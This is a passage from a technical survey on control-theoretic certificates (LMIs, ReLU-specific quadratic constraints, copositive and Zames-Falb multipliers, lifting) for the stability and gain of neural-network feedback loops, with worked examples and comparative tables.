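The two neurons cancel, so the model is just x⁺ = 0.5x. But a diagonal Λ weights a separate inequality for each neuron, and these inequalities do not require the two activations to be the same function. They allow w₁ = x and w₂ = 0, which gives the unstable system x⁺ = 1.1x, so the LMI has no solution.

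Using the fact that a ReLU's output is always either 0 or its input doesn't help as long as each neuron has its own constraint, because w₁ = x and w₂ = 0 both satisfy it. The missing fact is that both neurons apply the same curve. The pairs (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) are then two points on one graph, and the slope inequality applies to them:

(w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂ − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0

In Example B v₁ = v₂, so the left side is −(w₁ − w₂)², and w₁ must equal w₂. Take V = x² and add this constraint with weight 1. The expression in the LMI becomes

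−0.75x² + 0.6x(w₁ − w₂) − 0.64(w₁ − w₂)²

which is negative whenever x is not zero. The loop is stable, and the loss is gone.

The same effect can make a gain bound too large while leaving it finite. Replacing 0.6 with 0.4 and adding a disturbance d gives the true model x⁺ = 0.5x + d, which has a gain of 2. Any bound certified with diagonal multipliers must also hold for x⁺ = 0.9x + d, which has a gain of 10, so the bound cannot be below 10.

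With more neurons, one can compare every pair. For two neurons, put weights λ₁ and λ₂ on their own sector inequalities and a weight γ on the comparison. The sum is wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q is the matrix

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | λ₁ + γ | −γ |
| Neuron 2 | −γ | λ₂ + γ |

The multiplier matrix is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and no row or column has a negative sum. The diagonal multiplier is the special case γ = 0.

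Q need not be symmetric. If an activation has slopes in [0, 1], a neuron with a larger input v has an output w and a remainder v − w that are both at least as large. The list of outputs and the list of remainders are therefore in the same order, and by the rearrangement inequality, shuffling one list cannot increase the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Each shuffle gives a valid constraint, and shuffles of three or more neurons can give a Q that is not symmetric. Willems and Brockett's inequalities use this idea. As Vahedi Noori and colleagues note, a 2002 theorem by Kulkarni and Safonov implies that doubly hyperdominant matrices form the largest class of Q that gives valid constraints of this kind for slope-restricted functions through the origin.

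A full Q has m² entries for m neurons, compared with m for a diagonal one, so 100 neurons need 10,000 weights instead of 100. The comparisons hold for the signals of a single trajectory but can fail for the differences between two trajectories, so one cannot simply reuse them to bound the incremental gain. They also don't help with Example A, because a network in which every activation is φ(v) = v satisfies them too.

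### Constraints that hold only for the ReLU

The conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0 describe the ReLU exactly. The last is already quadratic, and because it is an equality, its weight may have either sign, whereas a sector inequality needs a non-negative weight. This freedom does not help when D = 0, because the bottom-right block of the LMI then forces the weight to be positive.

The other two facts are linear, and a global stability proof cannot use them directly. Every term in the LMI is quadratic, and close to the origin a linear term would outweigh all the others. But w and w − v are never negative, so the product of any two such quantities is never negative either. For any neurons i and j,

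wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 and (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0.

Richardson and colleagues built their continuous-time criteria from products of this kind. The inequality wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0 shows the gain over the hyperdominant family. For the ReLU, the off-diagonal entries of Q must still be zero or negative, but the diagonal entries can take any value and there are no conditions on the row and column sums.

A small model shows what the products can do. Networks often pass a signal of either sign through ReLUs by splitting it into two halves, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Suppose a loop does this:

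x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.4(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The model is x⁺ = 0.8x, which is stable. With φ(v) = v in both neurons it would be x⁺ = 1.2x, so every slope-based certificate fails, including those with hyperdominant multipliers. Now write w₁ and w₂ for the two outputs and let s = w₁ − w₂ − x, which is zero in the real model. Multiplying out gives

−s² = w₁w₂ + (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) + w₁(x − w₁) + w₂(−x − w₂)

The first two terms on the right are products from the list above, and the last two are the equalities for the two neurons. So the solver can give all four a weight of 1 and get the constraint −s² ≥ 0, which forces s = 0. With V = x², the expression in the LMI is then (0.8x + 0.4s)² − x² − s², which is negative for every non-zero x, and the proof succeeds within a single time step.

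Example A has only one neuron, so the only products are w², w(w − v) and (w − v)². The squares are non-negative for every v and w, so they don't constrain the activation, and the line φ(v) = v also satisfies the equality w(w − v) = 0. For the same reason, ReLU constraints that covered only a single step did not improve on the slope constraints in the loop with the factor α, and both stopped at 0.65.

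Vahedi Noori and colleagues also examined positive homogeneity, which means that ReLU(βv) = β ReLU(v) for every β ≥ 0. This property lets one rescale each neuron before applying a constraint. Rescaling can enlarge the hyperdominant family, because a rescaled matrix may no longer have non-negative row sums. It does not enlarge the full set of products, because their weights can already include the scaling.

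### Copositive multipliers

One can combine all the products into a single condition. Stacking w − v and w gives a vector z with 2m non-negative entries for m neurons. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every z without negative entries, so each copositive Q gives a valid constraint for the ReLU. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) introduced such multipliers in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Multipliers* because the usual requirement, that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every real vector z, does not use the fact that z is non-negative.

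Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so Ebihara and colleagues restrict Q to sums S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and every copositive matrix of size up to four by four is such a sum. Since z has 2m entries, the restriction excludes no copositive matrices for one or two neurons.

The S part does not help satisfy the LMI. It adds zᵀSz, which is non-negative for every v and w, whether or not they lie on the ReLU's graph, so it only makes the expression harder to keep negative. If the LMI has a solution with some S, it also has one with S = 0. That leaves N, whose entries are the weights on the pairwise products. The tractable version of the copositive multiplier is therefore the same set of products as before, and only the intractable version contains more.

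The products are still useful. Ebihara and colleagues tested a recurrent network with six ReLU neurons while varying two of its weights over a grid. They combined hyperdominant multipliers with a broad family of sector constraints that treats the neurons as independent. Adding the copositive multipliers enlarged the region of weights for which they could prove stability. At one point on the grid, a simpler test that used only products of outputs, wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, succeeded where the combined hyperdominant and sector test failed, though neither type of information replaced the other in that comparison.

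However, hyperdominant multipliers are redundant once the other ReLU constraints are in place. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this by splitting a hyperdominant matrix into its diagonal and the rest. The diagonal part gives a weighted sum of the equalities wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) = 0, and each off-diagonal entry is a weight on a product wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ), both of which the other constraints already include.

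### The complete set, and what it still loses

The same work characterizes every inequality quadratic in v and w at one time step that the ReLU satisfies. For a fixed pattern of positive and negative inputs, the ReLU is linear, since w equals v for neurons with positive inputs and zero for those with negative inputs. The sizes |v₁|, …, |vₘ| can be any non-negative numbers. A quadratic expression in v and w then becomes a quadratic expression in these sizes, and it is non-negative throughout the pattern exactly when the matrix of the new expression is copositive. The ReLU satisfies the constraint if and only if this holds for all 2ᵐ patterns.

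"Complete" means the set contains every quadratic constraint of this form that the ReLU satisfies. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that only the ReLU and the flipped ReLU, min(0, v), satisfy all of them. The proof compares neurons in pairs, so it applies only when there are at least two neurons. A quadratic form takes the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w), so it cannot distinguish the two functions.

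Including the flipped ReLU is harmless by itself. A model with flipped ReLUs and no biases is the mirror image of the original, with the sign of every signal reversed, so it has the same stability and gain. But a static multiplier imposes its constraints separately at each time step, so the certificate must also cover a model whose activations are ReLUs at one step and flipped ReLUs at the next. In Example A, using the ReLU at positive states and the flipped ReLU at negative ones gives x⁺ = −1.8x, the same unstable model as before. Adding a second copy of the neuron would not change this. Excluding the switch requires a constraint that relates different time steps, such as w(k)w(k + 1) ≥ 0.

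Within a single step, the complete set can make the S-procedure exact. Suppose that D = 0 and C is square and invertible, so that v determines the state, as in a recurrent network with one neuron per state and an invertible weight matrix. If some quadratic V strictly decreases at every non-zero state of the real model, then the decrease, lowered slightly and written in terms of v and w, is a quadratic expression that is non-negative whenever w = ReLU(v). It therefore belongs to the complete set, and the solver can use it as the constraint. So if the LMI fails, no quadratic V decreases at every step. This assumes an exact check of copositivity, which the S + N restriction provides for up to four neurons.

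Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the complete set with the combination of equalities and copositive multipliers on a model with four states and four ReLUs, again scaling the activations by a factor α. They proved stability up to α = 0.699 with the combination and up to about 1.10 with the complete set. They also computed gain bounds for 20 values of α between 0 and 0.6, and the complete set gave smaller bounds once the ReLUs were active. The whole computation took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the combination.

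The number of unknowns needed for the constraints grows quickly with network size, because each sign pattern needs its own matrix N. Four neurons have 16 patterns and need about 200 unknowns. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns and need more than 56,000, and twenty neurons need about 220 million. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore recommend the smaller families for larger networks.

### Gains and costs on eight test systems

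The most informative comparison of cost and benefit is in the discrete-time study by Richardson and colleagues. They took eight systems from the control literature, with three to nine states and three to five neurons, multiplied the activations by α, and searched for the largest α at which each test could still prove global stability. The circle criterion is the LMI from the previous section, with a quadratic V and a diagonal Λ. The Popov criterion adds a term to V that depends on the activations. Each also has a version with ReLU constraints. The fifth test, by Park and colleagues, applies to any activation with the given sector and slope bounds and uses a more elaborate V. The table covers five of the eight systems. It gives the largest α as a percentage of the straight-line limit, which is the value of α at which the system becomes unstable with straight lines in place of the activations.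 The number of unknowns is in brackets:

| States, neurons | Circle | Circle, ReLU version | Popov | Popov, ReLU version | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 0.3% (48) | 0.6% (63) | 6.2% (51) | 49.7% (66) | 6.8% (579) |
| 3, 4 | 75.0% (10) | 97.6% (38) | 75.0% (14) | 97.6% (42) | 75.0% (207) |
| 6, 4 | 93.6% (25) | 93.7% (53) | 94.8% (29) | 95.4% (57) | 97.2% (402) |
| 6, 4 | 23.8% (25) | 47.7% (53) | 23.8% (29) | 61.0% (57) | 27.7% (402) |
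| 8, 4 | 48.2% (40) | 61.5% (68) | 48.3% (44) | 72.2% (72) | 51.6% (572) |

A ReLU loop can remain stable beyond the straight-line limit, so that limit is only a reference point for the ReLU versions of the tests, although Richardson and colleagues treat it as an upper limit for all the tests. In Example A, with the ReLU scaled by α, the straight-line limit is about α = 0.38, but the ReLU loop is stable up to about α = 1.15.

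In the second system with six states, the ReLU constraints raise the range that a quadratic V can certify from 24% of the straight-line limit to 48%, and the ReLU version of Popov reaches 61%. Park's test reaches only 28%, with seven times as many unknowns as the ReLU version of Popov. The benefit of the ReLU constraints depends heavily on the system. In the first system with six states, they hardly matter, and Park's general test is the best of the five. In two of the systems that the table leaves out, all the tests reach the limit. One of these is a positive system, where the straight line is already the worst case.

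For m neurons, the ReLU version of the circle criterion replaces the m diagonal weights with two full matrices, which have 2m² entries in total. With 100 states and 100 neurons, the number of unknowns rises from 5,150 to 25,050. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the work per solver iteration is proportional to the cube of this number, so each iteration would take about 115 times as long. None of their systems has more than five neurons, so they did not test the benefit for networks of realistic size.

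The improvement can be larger for gain bounds. In a model with four states and two ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues certified a gain of 34.4 with hyperdominant multipliers and 7.6 with ReLU constraints, both within one time step. In the two-neuron network from the first section, ReLU constraints within one time step lower the bound from 14.22 to 4.017, and they obtained the rest of the improvement by relating time steps.

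### Larger networks and other activations

In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) study feedforward networks and identify treating neurons independently as a main source of conservatism for ReLUs. They divide the neurons into small blocks and relate only those within a block, because constraining all pairs in a whole network takes too much computation. One way they form blocks is by grouping neurons whose incoming weights point in similar directions. In Example B, the extreme case, two neurons have identical incoming weights.

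The complete set extends to the leaky ReLU, which is a ReLU plus a linear term. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derive a complete set for MaxMin, an activation that returns its two inputs with the larger one first. This set needs only two positive semidefinite conditions and no copositivity. MaxMin is linear on each side of the line v₁ = v₂, and a quadratic form has the same value at v and −v, so a condition that holds on one side of the line also holds on the other.

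Tanh has no linear pieces, so Khalife and colleagues fit constraints to the curve numerically. They choose sample points on and off the graph and solve for a quadratic function that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others. They then prove, using sums of squares, that the function is non-negative on the whole graph. For tanh they get nine constraints per neuron, while the generic description has two, the sector bound and w² ≤ 1.

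Khalife and colleagues compared the fitted and generic constraints on 27 network architectures, with 100 random networks for each. The generic constraints gave output intervals that were on average between 38.7% and 94.8% wider, depending on the architecture. For the largest networks, with six layers of 64 neurons and 40 inputs, the fitted constraints took 378 seconds per network, compared with 17.6 seconds for the generic ones. They verified the fitted constraints only for neuron inputs between −20 and 20, so a proof of global stability cannot rely on those constraints.

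## Slack from static multipliers, which ignore time

The constraints described so far apply to each time step separately. None of them requires a neuron to use the same activation function from one step to the next, so the certificate also covers models whose activation functions change over time. A trained network's activation functions are fixed, and a bound that ignores this can be far too large.

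### A static certificate covers a switching system

For a neuron with input v and output w, the ratio δ = w/v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (v, w). In a real network, the curve φ determines δ for each v, but the sector inequality allows δ to take any value between 0 and 1 at every step. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, write the sector condition as w(k) = Δ(k)v(k), where Δ(k) is a diagonal matrix of slopes that can differ from step to step.

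Suppose the stability LMI with a diagonal multiplier has a solution. Substituting w = Δv turns its constraint term into a sum of terms 2λᵢδᵢ(1 − δᵢ)vᵢ², none of which is negative. So V falls at every step of

x(k+1) = (A + BΔ(k)C) x(k)

for every sequence of slopes between 0 and 1. This is a switching system, in which something outside the model may pick a new matrix at each step. Multipliers that compare neurons do not rule this out. They make all neurons share one curve within a step, but the next step can use another curve.

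The loop with the factor α from the previous section shows the cost. It has one neuron, and its equation is

v(k+1) = 0.5 v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1))

Let the slope alternate between 1 and 0. Two steps then multiply v by 0.25 − 1.92α, which reaches −1 at α = 0.651. With α = 0.7 the signals grow:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope δ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input v | 1 | −0.9 | −1.094 | 0.985 | 1.197 |
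| Output w | 1 | 0 | −1.094 | 0 | 1.197 |

*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) gives 0.6510 as the largest α that the circle criterion can certify, which matches the switching system's stability limit to the precision reported. The static certificate is therefore exact for the switching system, and all its slack in this loop comes from allowing the activation to switch.

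### The further loss from one quadratic storage function

A static certificate can also fail when the switching system is stable, because it uses a single quadratic V for all slopes. To measure this loss, we need the exact growth rate of a switching system.

Every matrix A + BΔC is a weighted average of the 2ᵐ matrices obtained by setting each of the m slopes to 0 or 1. Call these matrices A₁, A₂ and so on. Their joint spectral radius is

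ρ = lim max ‖A_σ(k) … A_σ(2) A_σ(1)‖^(1/k) as k → ∞

where the maximum is over all sequences σ of k choices. It is the fastest average growth per step that any switching sequence can produce. The system is stable under all switching, including switching between the averages, exactly when ρ < 1. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*, recount these facts along with a negative result by Blondel and Tsitsiklis: no algorithm can decide in general whether ρ ≤ 1, even for two matrices.

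A quadratic V gives an upper bound on ρ. If V(Aᵢx) ≤ g²V(x) for every matrix and every x, then ρ ≤ g, and a solver can find the smallest such g. For n states, this g is at most √n times ρ. Parrilo and Jadbabaie (2007), in *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares*, trace this result to John's ellipsoid theorem. For any s above ρ, there is a norm, with unit ball K, in which no Aᵢ stretches a vector by more than s. By John's theorem, some ellipsoid E fits inside K and contains K when enlarged by √n. Each Aᵢ therefore maps E into sK, which lies inside s√n E, so the quadratic function with level set E gives the bound s√n.

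The factor √n can really occur. Parrilo and Jadbabaie give a pair of 2 × 2 matrices, based on a construction by Ando and Shih, with ρ = 1 and a best quadratic bound of √2. One can build the pair into a network with two neurons. Call it Example C:

x₁⁺ = r(x₁ + φ(x₂ − x₁))

x₂⁺ = r(x₁ − φ(x₁ + x₂))

If δ₁ and δ₂ are the slopes at some step, the new state is

x₁⁺ = r((1 − δ₁)x₁ + δ₁x₂) and x₂⁺ = r((1 − δ₂)x₁ − δ₂x₂).

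Both entries are r times a weighted average of x₁ and either x₂ or −x₂, so the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| shrinks by at least the factor r at every step. The model is therefore stable for every r < 1, even with switching. At r = 1, a ReLU network that starts at (1, 0) stays there, so the stability limit is exactly r = 1.

Now try V = ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂². With both slopes at 0, the state (1, 0) moves to (r, r), and V goes from a to r²(a + 2b + c). With both slopes at 1, the state (0, 1) moves to (r, −r), and V goes from c to r²(a − 2b + c). If V falls in both cases, adding the inequalities gives 2r²(a + c) < a + c, so r must be below 1/√2, or about 0.707. The solver does get that far: with V = x₁² + x₂² and both weights λᵢ equal to 1/2, the expression in the LMI at r = 1/√2 is

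−½(w₁ − x₂)² − ½(w₂ − x₂)²

and it is negative for every non-zero (x, w) when r is smaller. Comparing the two neurons would not help, because they have the same slope at both of the steps that cause the trouble.

The √n limit applies to growth rates but not to gains. At r = 0.8, the state in Example C shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, yet the LMI has no solution, so it gives no finite gain bound.

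The number of matrices also limits the error. Blondel and Nesterov's *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* shows that the quadratic bound is at most ρ times the square root of that number. A model with one neuron has two matrices, so its factor is at most √2 however many states it has. A model with ten neurons has 1,024 matrices, so its factor is at most 32, and √n is the smaller limit if the model has fewer than 1,024 states.

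Both limits describe the worst case. For three randomly generated 4 × 4 matrices, Parrilo and Jadbabaie obtained a quadratic bound of 9.761. A product of two of the matrices shows that ρ is at least 8.915, so the bound is at most 9.5% too high, while the theorems guarantee only 73%. A polynomial V of degree four lowered the bound to 8.92, and in the 2 × 2 example such a polynomial brings the bound as close to 1 as desired.

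Another remedy is to let V rise within a block of k steps and require only that it falls from the start of the block to the end. The factor √n still applies to the set of all products of k matrices, but taking the kth root reduces it to n^(1/(2k)). With 100 states, this lowers the largest possible error from a factor of 10 to 1.26 at k = 10. However, the number of products grows exponentially with k. For a single neuron, it rises from two at k = 1 to 1,024 at k = 10.

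Longer products do not remove the loss from switching. In the loop with the factor α, the alternating slopes make the signals grow, so stability cannot be proved with any storage function unless the constraints exclude the switch.

### Comparing an activation with its own past

In the table for α = 0.7, the input moves from −0.9 at step 1 to −1.094 at step 2, a change of 0.194, while the output changes by 1.094. No fixed curve with slopes between 0 and 1 can do this. To put this into a constraint, let u = v − w be the part of the input that remains after subtracting the output. For a fixed activation with slopes in [0, 1], any two steps k and l satisfy

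(w(k) − w(l))(u(k) − u(l)) ≥ 0

This applies the comparison that resolved Example B to one neuron at two times instead of two neurons at one time. For steps 1 and 2 in the table, the left side is 1.094 × (−0.9), which is negative.

For a fixed activation, the sequences w and u are in the same order, so the rearrangement inequality applies to them as it did to separate neurons:

Σ w(k)u(k) ≥ Σ w(k)u(k − j)

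for every shift j, forwards or backwards in time. Signals before the start count as zero. That does no harm, because φ(0) = 0 puts the point (0, 0) on the same curve. One can then combine the shifts with weights hⱼ ≥ 0 whose sum is at most 1:

Σ w(k) [u(k) − Σⱼ hⱼ u(k − j)] ≥ 0

The weights hⱼ define a Zames-Falb multiplier. O'Shea proposed such multipliers in the 1960s, and Zames and Falb gave a rigorous proof for continuous time in 1968. If the activation is odd, meaning φ(−v) = −φ(v), the weights can have either sign as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1.

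*On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Su, Seiler and colleagues, 2021) proves that O'Shea-Zames-Falb constraints describe a fixed activation completely. If two signals with finite energy satisfy all of these constraints, including those with time-varying weights, a single increasing function can reproduce the signals as its input and output to any desired accuracy. The paper also proves that time-varying weights give no advantage when the loop's matrices are fixed.

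Carrasco and colleagues searched for these multipliers in six one-neuron loops from the control literature. The table gives the largest α at which each test proves stability for all activations with slopes in [0, 1]. The horizon is the largest shift the multiplier may use, and the last column gives the α at which φ(v) = v makes the loop unstable:

| Loop | Static (circle) | Zames-Falb, horizon 1 | Zames-Falb, best horizon | Limit for φ(v) = v |
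|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | 12.996 | 13.028 | 36.100 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.740 | 0.802 | 2.746 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.305 | 0.312 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 1.531 | 2.590 | 3.824 | 7.907 |
| 5 | 1.027 | 2.448 | 2.448 | 2.448 |
| 6 | 0.651 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 1.087 |

Zames-Falb multipliers raise the certified range by a factor of 1.4 in loop 6 and by a factor of 16 in loop 1. Most of the gain usually comes from a single step of memory, although loop 4 reached its best result at a horizon of 24. A much longer horizon can slightly lower the computed value. In loop 1, it fell from 13.0284 at horizon 6 to 13.0280 at horizon 100, which Carrasco and colleagues attribute to numerical error in the larger problems.

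For loop 6, the loop with the factor α, Vahedi Noori and colleagues quote a Zames-Falb limit of 1.087, which holds only for odd activations. Without that assumption the limit is 0.9115. It cannot be higher, because the loop can cycle when the activation is φ(v) = min(v, 1), whose slopes are 1 and 0. At α = 0.92, for example, the loop can repeat the inputs 2.063, 1.030 and −2.172 forever. Solving for a three-step cycle of this kind shows that it first appears at α = 0.9115. The Zames-Falb test is therefore exact for this loop over the whole class of slope-restricted activations.

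Carrasco had conjectured that whenever the Zames-Falb test fails, some slope-restricted activation makes the loop unstable. Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved a weaker statement. The test gives the same answer for a single loop as for several copies of it whose activation acts on all copies jointly, and it is exact when any number of copies is allowed.

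The conjecture is false. In *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, Kharitenko (2026) examines a loop with two states and one activation. Zames-Falb multipliers exist for this loop only up to a slope of about 1.841, but a richer family proves stability up to 2.1466, and the loop is known to be unstable from 2.1471. ChatGPT 5.5 supplied a small counterexample on two time steps that helped lead to the result. Zames-Falb multipliers contain only products of w with u. The richer family adds products of w with w and of u with u, which it can do because both sequences have the same order. When the time steps are sorted by value, the gaps between neighbouring values are non-negative, and so are all products of two gaps. This gives a copositivity condition, like the one for the ReLU, for each possible order. A window of five steps has 720 orders when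 zero is included, so recovering the remaining 14% of the range takes a lot of computation.

### The finite filter and the larger LMI

A Zames-Falb inequality holds for sums over time, but the term at a single step can be negative. The LMI therefore has to include past signals. For a horizon of N, a filter stores the last N values of v and w, which together with x form a larger state x̂. With n states and m neurons, x̂ has n + 2mN entries.

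At each step, the filter outputs a vector r(k) that contains the present and the stored values of v and w. The gain condition becomes

V(x̂⁺) − V(x̂) + |e|² − γ²|d|² + rᵀMr ≤ 0

where V = x̂ᵀPx̂ and the solver chooses P, γ² and the entries of M. For one neuron and N = 1, the new term is

rᵀMr = 2[w(k)u(k) − h₁w(k)u(k−1) − h₋₁w(k−1)u(k)]

up to a positive factor, with h₁ and h₋₁ non-negative and h₁ + h₋₁ ≤ 1. The last product handles the backward shift without using any future signals, since it simply waits until step k to pair the earlier output with the present u.

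The proof uses the same summation as for a static multiplier, because the sum of rᵀMr from step 0 to any later step T is never negative. Unlike in the static case, V depends on recent neuron signals as well as on x, so it can rise and fall with the contributions of individual steps.

In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori and colleagues apply this filter to several neurons at once. Each weight hⱼ becomes a matrix, so the certificate can relate any neuron to any other up to N steps earlier. For the ReLU, they add constraints on products of non-negative quantities at different times, such as wᵢ(k)wⱼ(k−1) ≥ 0. These rule out the switch to a flipped ReLU that static constraints cannot exclude in Example A.

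In exact arithmetic, a longer horizon never gives a worse bound, because padding P and M with zero rows and columns turns any solution for N into a solution for N + 1.

### Lifting, and why it closes the gap more slowly

Lifting lets static multipliers relate different time steps without a filter. It treats a block of N steps as a single large step from the state at the start of the block to the state at its end, and stacks all the activations inside the block into one vector with mN entries, to which the multipliers apply. The storage function still depends only on the original n states, and it may rise inside a block as long as it falls from one block to the next. Stacking preserves the energy of both the disturbance and the output, so a gain bound for the lifted model also holds for the original.

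However, the constraints only require the activation to be the same curve within each block. It can be a different curve in the next block, so lifting makes switching less frequent but doesn't rule it out.

In the table for α = 0.7, the inputs 1 and −0.9 in steps 0 and 1 give the outputs 1 and 0, as a ReLU would. In steps 2 and 3, the inputs −1.094 and 0.985 give −1.094 and 0, as a flipped ReLU would. A certificate with blocks of two steps has to allow for this alternation, so it cannot prove stability above α = 0.651. The same limit holds with the ReLU constraints, because a ReLU and a flipped ReLU satisfy the same quadratic constraints.

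The experiments by Vahedi Noori and colleagues are consistent with this. Blocks of two steps did no better than single steps, with either the slope constraints or the ReLU constraints. With five steps, the slope constraints reached 0.864 and the ReLU constraints reached 4.30. With twelve steps, the slope constraints reached only 0.891, while a Zames-Falb filter of horizon 1 certified 0.911.

Lifting can still tighten gain bounds considerably. For the same study's model with four states and two ReLUs, blocks of six steps lowered the slope-based bound from 34.4 to 4.26 and the ReLU bound from 7.56 to 3.13. Both bounds were still falling at six steps, so the study does not show where they would level off.

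### All the bounds for one small network

The two-neuron network behind the bounds of 14.22 and 1.136 provides a direct comparison of these methods. Each neuron's output affects both neurons from the next step on, and the effect then fades geometrically:

| Source | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of neuron 1 | −0.13, then times 0.98 per step | −0.30, then times 0.97 per step |
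| Output of neuron 2 | 0.21, then times 0.92 per step | −0.10, then times 0.91 per step |

Disturbances d₁ and d₂ enter the inputs of neurons 1 and 2, and the output e is the output of neuron 1. The table gives the gain bounds that Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed, with the average run time in seconds in brackets. In the static rows, N means lifting with blocks of N + 1 steps, so that both methods reach equally far back:

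| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, static with lifting | 14.22 (0.43) | 8.910 (0.31) | 6.473 (0.36) | 3.308 (0.50) |
| Slope, dynamic | 14.22 (0.39) | 1.787 (0.40) | 1.698 (0.57) | 1.698 (0.76) |
| ReLU, static with lifting | 4.017 (0.41) | 3.761 (0.36) | 3.410 (0.57) | 2.357 (0.79) |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 (0.46) | 1.554 (0.62) | 1.300 (0.90) | 1.136 (1.34) |

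Adding one step of memory to the multiplier lowers the slope-based bound from 14.22 to 1.787, with almost no extra computing time. Lifting over four steps lowers it only to 3.308.

The dynamic slope bound stops improving at 1.698 because no valid bound for slope-restricted activations can be lower. This class includes the case where both activations are φ(v) = v. The network is then linear, and its frequency response gives a gain of 1.698, reached when the disturbance is a slow oscillation with a period of about 17 steps. The static bound for the class is therefore 8.4 times too high. The published numbers do not separate how much of this excess is due to switching and how much is due to the quadratic storage function.

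The ReLU network's gain must be smaller than 1.698, since the ReLU bound is 1.136. Vahedi Noori and colleagues give no lower bound, but we can find one by hand. A single pulse d₁ = 1 at step 0 makes neuron 1 output 1, which pushes the inputs of both neurons below zero from then on. Both ReLUs stay off, so the output has energy 1, the same as the disturbance, and the gain is at least 1.

A small pulse beforehand gives a slightly larger ratio. With d₂ = 0.21 at step 0 and d₁ = 1 at step 1, neuron 2 outputs 0.21 at step 0. This adds 0.21 × 0.21 to the input of neuron 1 a step later, so neuron 1 outputs 1.0441. Both neurons then stay off. The disturbance has energy 1 + 0.21² = 1.0441 and the output has energy 1.0441², so the square root of output energy over disturbance energy is √1.0441, or about 1.022.

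The true gain therefore lies between 1.022 and 1.136. The best certificate is at most 11% too high, while the bound of 14.22 is 12.5 to 13.9 times the true gain, and nearly all of that bound comes from the method of proof rather than the network.

The share of the excess attributed to ignoring time depends on which information is added first. Adding dynamic slope constraints first reduces 14.22 by a factor of 8.4, and specifying that the activation is a ReLU then reduces it by at least another factor of 1.5. If the static ReLU constraints come first, they reduce it by a factor of 3.5, and the links across time then reduce it by another factor of 3.5.

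Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe this as one small academic example, and it does not establish a typical ratio. In the six loops that Carrasco and colleagues tested, the benefit of dynamic multipliers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 16, but these factors compare stability limits for single neurons, not gains. In the positive one-neuron model with a gain of 10, the static bound was already exact, so links across time would not have improved it.

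The run times of about a second also do not hold for larger networks. With 100 states, 100 neurons and N = 3, the larger state has 700 entries, so P alone has 245,350 unknowns, and a full set of slope multipliers adds another 70,000. With a diagonal static multiplier, the whole problem has 5,150 unknowns. By the cubic estimate that Richardson and colleagues use, each solver iteration takes about 230,000 times as long for the larger problem.

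Comparing each neuron only with its own past takes 700 weights instead of 70,000, although P stays as large. These comparisons also remain valid in networks with biases. Pauli and colleagues point out that moving a non-zero equilibrium to the origin shifts each neuron's curve by a different amount, so the neurons no longer share one activation and comparisons between them become invalid. Comparing a neuron with its own past only requires its curve to stay the same over time, which it still does after the shift. The products specific to the ReLU can fail after such a shift because the shifted outputs can be negative.

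## Why bounds on the difference between two trajectories are harder to tighten

In the two-neuron network from the first section, constraints specific to the ReLU and constraints linking values at different times lowered the gain bound from 14.22 to 1.136. These constraints describe a single trajectory, and the gain compares that trajectory with staying at rest. Robustness claims usually compare two trajectories, neither of which is at rest, and most of the sharper constraints do not hold for the difference between them.

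### Where incremental bounds come in

Suppose a recurrent network predicts a reactor's temperature from a sensor signal, and the measured signal d₂ differs slightly from the true signal d₁. An engineer wants to know how much this error can change the prediction. A gain bound γ limits the norms of the two outputs to γ‖d₁‖ and γ‖d₂‖, so it guarantees only that the outputs differ by at most γ(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖), however close the two signals are. A bound L on the incremental gain limits the difference to L‖d₁ − d₂‖.

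Stability proofs face a similar problem when biases or constant inputs move the equilibrium. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020) study a controller that must bring a plant's output to a reference value chosen by the operator, in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*. Each reference has its own steady state, with different neuron inputs. They write the LMI for the deviation from the steady state, so the reference drops out of the linear equations. The slope inequality does not depend on the reference either, so one solution with a diagonal multiplier proves convergence for every reference and every starting state.

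### Why comparisons between neurons fail

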